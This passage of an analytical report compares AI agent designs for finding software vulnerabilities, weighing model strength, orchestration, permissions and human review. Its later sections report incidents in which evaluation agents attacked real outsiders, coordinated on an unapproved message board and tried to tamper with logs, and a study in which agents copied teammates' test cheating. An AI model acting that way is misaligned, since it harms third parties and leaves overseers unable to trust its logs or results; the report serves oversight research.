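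AISLE then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the checks. The team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings, with help from coding assistants, and reported several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers soon confirmed some of them, and its security team began investigating a memory flaw that was about 26 years old. AISLE spent less than $100 on models that weekend, including the cost of a scan of OpenBSD.

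So a weak model can find real flaws in a whole codebase if ordinary software makes it read every file. The hard part is then separating the real flaws from the false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of those files would produce 350 false alarms, and AISLE needed people and coding assistants for the final sorting. Fort doesn't report what share of the surviving findings were real, and the $100 doesn't include the team's time. The scanner also reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier. AISLE sells that system, so it has an interest in showing that the system matters more than the model.

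Provos's workflow requires more of the model. An orchestrator reads a journal of the investigation to decide which agent to send next, and never reads the program's code. In the OpenBSD test, the Sonnet 4.6 agent identified the flaw in code Provos had chosen, but couldn't produce a proof because its container couldn't run OpenBSD. Provos got the proof by working directly with Opus 4.6 and guiding it. The agent's result is closer to recognising a flaw in supplied code than to finding one in an operating system.

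In a later, more convincing search, Provos changed only the model, to the open-weight GLM-5.1, and the same workflow found a previously unknown flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years. GLM-5.1 used an average of 27 million tokens per run, compared with roughly 10 million for Claude models, but its low price kept the cost per run close to Sonnet's $30. Provos still used the stronger Opus 4.7 to work out how serious the flaw was.

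Provos's tests support only a weaker version of his claim, repeated in APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026), that finding vulnerabilities is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". A smaller Qwen model couldn't run the workflow at all, and in the original post on his site he writes that the quality of the model sets the floor for what orchestration can achieve.

Small models seem to struggle most with proving a flaw. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran 12 configurations of Qwen models on a single graphics card. Each configuration attempted ten CyberGym tasks three times in the same harness, and succeeded in between 12 and 21 of its 30 runs. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the agent named the right function and problem, but only the successful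 runs turned that idea into an input that crashed the program. The agents started with a description of each flaw, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would search without one. But they fit Microsoft's experience with much larger models, where most of MDASH's failures also came at the prove stage.

### Open models in autumn 2026

Newer open-weight models have closed much of the gap. Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran DeepSec with 24 combinations of model and agent software, using the detailed prompt each time. GLM-5.3 found the most security flaws, an average of 121 per run, compared with 105.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76.5 for Claude Opus 5. The largest Qwen 3.8 model that García-Carrasco and colleagues ran on their single graphics card found 96.

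OpenAI's models produced a smaller share of reports that were false or remained unproven. The share was 5.9% for Sol, compared with 15.0% for GLM-5.3. Some of these differences may come from the agent software, because Sol ran in Codex, Opus in Claude Code and GLM-5.3 in a third program.

Lbath and colleagues surveyed evidence up to November 7, 2026, and concluded that open-weight models can now find and validate flaws in real software without human help and with an expert's precision, which they set at about nine correct reports in ten. By their dating, open-weight models reached this level in October 2026, about 14 months after the first system of any kind did.

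The evidence for that date is thin. It rests on a test in which 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports were correct. This appears to be Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, where one version of that model had a false-report rate of 5.5%. Their test covered one codebase, and the model found only 50 flaws per run, less than half as many as GLM-5.3. Because the survey grades precision, a model that finds few flaws can reach the expert level if it makes few false reports.

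By other measures, open models are somewhat closer to the frontier. On 12 security benchmarks, open models matched the scores of closed models about eight months later. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models.

Code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years is still an exception. A survey by Lbath and colleagues found expert precision on such code only in systems restricted to selected partners, starting with Mythos Preview. AISLE found FreeBSD bugs in code of this kind, but its precision is unknown, so these finds don't meet the survey's standard. The survey also rates each model together with its harness, so it can't show how much either contributed.

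### Which parts a better model could replace

Instructions on how to search are the easiest part of a workflow to replace. The map of functions that helped Gemma did not help GPT-5.5 find more flaws, and Winfunc is already removing its detailed instructions for tracing data. A stronger model may also need less help dividing up a long job, if the job is divided only because weaker models lose track.

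Saving money is another reason to divide the work. In the August version of MDASH, Microsoft's small model handles up to 90% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 does the hardest ones. Suleyman and Gallot say this costs half as much as their best earlier combination, and the any-crash score is almost the same as in June. Even if one strong model could do everything, a company might prefer to pay for it only for tasks that a cheaper one can't do.

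Models can check their own findings to some extent, but they still discard real ones. Across the 24 combinations in Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, the rechecking stage kept 3,979 real findings and discarded 455, or about 10% of the total, counting ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. A better model might discard fewer, but it would still be prone to repeating its own misunderstandings.

Better reasoning does little to reduce the need for stored state, because a new session can't access what another agent found last month unless software has saved it. Provos could switch to GLM-5.1 without changing the workflow partly because each investigation's history was in the journal rather than in a model's context window.

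Removing duplicates also becomes more important when a team uses several models. The 48 DeepSec runs produced about 3,350 confirmed security findings, covering 265 different flaws. GLM-5.3 found only 160 of them in its two runs, and 38 were found by just one model. A team that wants to find most of the flaws therefore has to combine models or repeat its searches, and each extra run mostly reports flaws the team already knows about. A model can judge whether two reports describe the same flaw, but only if the harness has kept the earlier report, the version of the code, and the test that proved the flaw.

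## Which design is easier for people to oversee

The records that help a harness avoid repeating work also help people check what its agents did. In a staged workflow, a person can inspect the work between stages, while an open-ended agent may make hundreds of choices before anyone reviews them.

People who oversee these agents want them to stay within the systems they have permission to test, and want to understand afterwards what the agents did and why. They also want to decide for themselves who hears about a flaw and which fixes go into the software. Dividing the work into stages can help with permissions and records, but a person can approve the reports and fixes in any design.

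### Keeping an agent within its permissions

A staged workflow can give each agent only the access its job requires. An agent that maps a codebase only needs to read it, one that tests a suspected flaw has to build and run the program, and one that writes fixes has to change files. An open-ended agent may decide to do any of these jobs at any time, so it tends to get all the permissions at once.

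Cloudflare uses stages to limit what each part of its system can do. Its validators can't file findings, and the agent that prepares fixes can't merge them into the main code. Before the triage system writes anything to production, a person has to approve a dry run, which shows what would change without changing it.

The limit on what an agent can reach doesn't depend on whether its work is divided into stages, though. An agent in the offline container that Carlini and colleagues used can't reach anyone else's computer, however freely it behaves, unless it escapes the container. A ten-stage workflow with open internet access is less contained than a single agent without internet access.

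Narrow permissions also limit the damage when something misleads an agent. These agents read code written by strangers, and a comment in that code may contain instructions meant for the agent. Nie and colleagues describe ZT-ICAS, a vulnerability scanner that neutralises such text and limits the tools its agents can use. In tests, these limits reduced successful manipulation without slowing the scanner too much. Such safeguards are still unusual in research. Of the 100 papers in the survey, 13 describe a layer that enforces rules on the agent, and 5 measure whether the agent stays within its authorised scope.

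Permissions can also grow while a system is running. Cloudflare's agents can use the wishlist to request configuration files from live systems. A person usually has to supply these, so the wishlist works as an approval point. But Cloudflare says the system can partly meet some requests itself by having a coding agent read the logs after a run and rebuild the container. This is sensible for a missing compiler but would be risky for network access, and Cloudflare doesn't say which requests need a person's approval.

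An agent can also expand its range of targets. Cloudflare's tracing agent adds tasks in other repositories without human approval, which does no harm because Cloudflare owns them all. A consultancy with permission to test only one product would need to have a person approve each new target or restrict the agent to a fixed list.

### Working out what happened

Cloudflare's database labels results by run, repository and stage, so a reviewer who doubts a finding can look up the hunter's report and the validator's assessment of it. An open-ended agent's log may contain more detail, since it can include every command. But the log is one long sequence, and someone who wants to know why the agent never examined the login code may have to read the whole log.

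A record of each handover shows what an agent concluded, but not necessarily why. Nie and colleagues want systems to record more about each claim, including its source, the tool or model that produced it and whether anyone has validated it. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act but whose behaviour people cannot yet audit. Only one of the 100 papers measures how accurately its agents use their tools.

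Even with good records of every stage, people can miss a failure of the whole system. Suppose a mapping agent describes an administration page as reachable only from inside the company. A hunter later finds a flaw in the page, and a validator dismisses it because, according to the map, no outsider could get there. The hunter and validator both worked properly with the information they had. If the page is in fact public, the map is wrong, but the final report leaves out the flaw, so its reader has no finding to question. Mandiant guards against this by requiring a consultant to approve the threat model.

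A workflow can also change after people have approved it. Cloudflare's feedback agent, for example, rewrites instructions during a run. An engineer who reviewed the original instructions may therefore know little about the ones the agents followed, unless the harness keeps every version and someone reads the changes.

### Who approves reports and fixes

Cloudflare requires a person to review every fix before it goes into the code. The system blocks a patch that fails the automatic tests and alerts a person, but one that passes still has to wait for review. Cloudflare calls this review non-negotiable, partly because it leaves a record the company can use to show it followed its own procedures for changing software.

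A simple harness can also include a human check. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues sent the most severe findings to professional triagers, who validated them before anyone told the maintainers. This check comes after the search, so it works the same way whether the findings come from one agent, a swarm or a pipeline.

There are good reasons to keep a person at this point. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Wheeler tells developers not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. Wheeler cites a study by the password manager company 1Password, which tested AI models on vulnerabilities that needed complex fixes. The models fully fixed the flaw without materially changing the program's behavior only 26.0% of the time. In 53.9% of cases, they left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. In the remaining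 fifth, they presumably fixed the flaw but materially changed the program's behavior.

Wheeler also reports objections to the study. News summaries often left out that it covered only complex vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits found that some prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests. By its count, 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the task, although it acknowledges that a patch can block one attack without fully repairing the flaw. Results from PatchBench, a separate test on C and C++ code, fall between these figures. Agents correctly fixed roughly half of its 213 vulnerabilities, and the best agent fixed 59%. Every agent failed on the same 67.

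Cloudflare's automatic test mainly checks that a patch stops a known attack, so it is closer to the 86% measure than to a check for a full repair. The reviewer must catch patches that pass this test but are still wrong, which can be slow work. 1Password's researchers argue that understanding a complex patch well enough to approve it often takes at least as much knowledge as writing a good one.

Some actions need less oversight than others. Nie and colleagues suggest that agents can summarise documents unsupervised, while people should be able to review their triage and suggested patches. They would require explicit approval, or an automatic check against a policy, before an agent runs an exploit, changes a live system or discloses a flaw. A team can apply these rules to either design, but a staged workflow makes it easier to see where each rule applies.

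### When reviewers can't keep up

A gate's usefulness is limited by how much attention people can give it. Cloudflare says a typical run on a repository of about 30,000 lines finds 80 distinct bugs and proposes patches for them in about 14 hours. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each patch would need a full working week. Cloudflare has people review the ten or so most urgent patches first and deploys them within five days. The rest follow over 15 to 20 days. Its engineers acknowledge that the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to reviewing and landing fixes.

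The wishlist is also too long for people to read closely. Reading its 25,472 entries at two minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks. Many are probably repeats, but sorting them would need software or another agent.

Anthropic's human review has come under the same pressure. Carlini and colleagues warned in April that they might eventually have to relax it, and promised to announce any change beforehand. By October, Anthropic was sending unreviewed reports to projects that had joined OSS Scanner. People remain in charge, because the maintainers who receive these reports still decide what to fix, but the maintainers now have to do the checking that Anthropic's reviewers used to do.

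Stages can reduce or increase the number of reports people have to read. A strict validator filters some out, while a harness that keeps filling gaps in its coverage produces more.

### How many research systems involve people

In their August 2026 survey, Nie and colleagues classify 95 of the 100 papers as describing fully autonomous systems. In 8 papers, people monitor the system and can review or approve its main results. In 5, the system needs a person's input at particular points, and in 3, a person works with it throughout. A paper can belong to several groups. PentestGPT, for example, is in all three groups that involve people, because a person can run the commands it suggests and report what happened.

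The survey lists 13 different papers across the three groups that involve people. It marks all but 5 of its 100 papers as fully autonomous, so at least 8 of those 13 must have that label. The label therefore means that a system can run without routine help, even if people have a say in the results. The text names only 44 of the 95 autonomous papers, perhaps as examples.

The survey separately lists 12 papers whose systems give their findings to a person for review, and 8 of these are not among the 13. In total, 21 papers record some human role, and nearly four in five of the surveyed papers record none.

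Dividing the work into stages doesn't seem to have brought people into the process. Nie and colleagues say that 90 of the 100 systems work through an ordered sequence of steps, so at least 85 must work this way with full autonomy. Their definition of a sequence is loose enough to include single agents that work in steps, but it is clearly easy to build a pipeline in which no person is involved when one stage passes work to the next.

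These figures are weak evidence of how companies supervise agents. The survey covers peer-reviewed research on all kinds of security tasks up to March 2026. Much of that research used practice targets, where an autonomous agent can do little harm.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

Some tests in 2026 affected outsiders. In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that agents in one of its evaluations took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our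 evaluations and internal use*).

Permissions played a part. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own incidents also involved models running without their normal cyber safeguards. In one, another company's misconfigured test environment let the model reach the internet. AISI has since changed its evaluation protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

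But internet access doesn't force an agent to attack anyone, so the models' behavior was also a cause. Anthropic found two recurring problems in its incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In October, AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often, so mistaking the real world for a test doesn't fully explain its behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may not behave as well when they don't think they are in a test.

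How much the design contributed is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved. Supposedly independent agents had become something like a swarm, so a diagram of how a system should work can be an unreliable guide to how it does work. Nobody has published a rerun of these tests with a staged workflow, the same model and the same permissions, so we don't know whether stages would have stopped the agents or only changed which ones took part.

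The investigation of the OpenAI incident was also brief, as Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and covered events from June 26 to July 13. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. Logs are weak evidence if the agents they describe can change them, so a harness needs to keep them where the agents can't alter them. AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. That kind of monitoring works with any design and doesn't rely on an agent's account of itself.

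Training may be a deeper cause. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

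### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also copy one another's bad behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade cheating to pass the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. In most experiments, agents could also see their teammates' submissions, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted them.

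Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

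Warnings helped if they came early enough. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating after three rounds from 30% to 12%. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% did when the record labeled it as accepted.

The closest equivalent in a search for vulnerabilities is an agent that edits a program so that its own attack works, as some of Cloudflare's agents did. In a swarm with a shared forum, many other agents could learn the trick from one agent's report, especially if the arbiter accepted it. A staged workflow has the same weakness if its hunters can read earlier findings in the database. Even if each hunter stayed within its assigned task, the results as a whole could become less reliable.

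Vaid's results also suggest that starting a stage with a fresh agent helps. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A harness that passes only short notes between stages may therefore prevent some bad behavior from carrying over, while an open-ended agent that stays in one session keeps more of what it has seen.

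These effects may differ in size in real searches. About four in five of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. None of the tasks involved looking for vulnerabilities. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. However, Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

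Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. In a vulnerability search, the harness could rerun each proof on a clean copy of the program before showing the report to other agents. It could also keep rejected reports out of the shared record, although Vaid didn't test whether that would stop the cheating from spreading.
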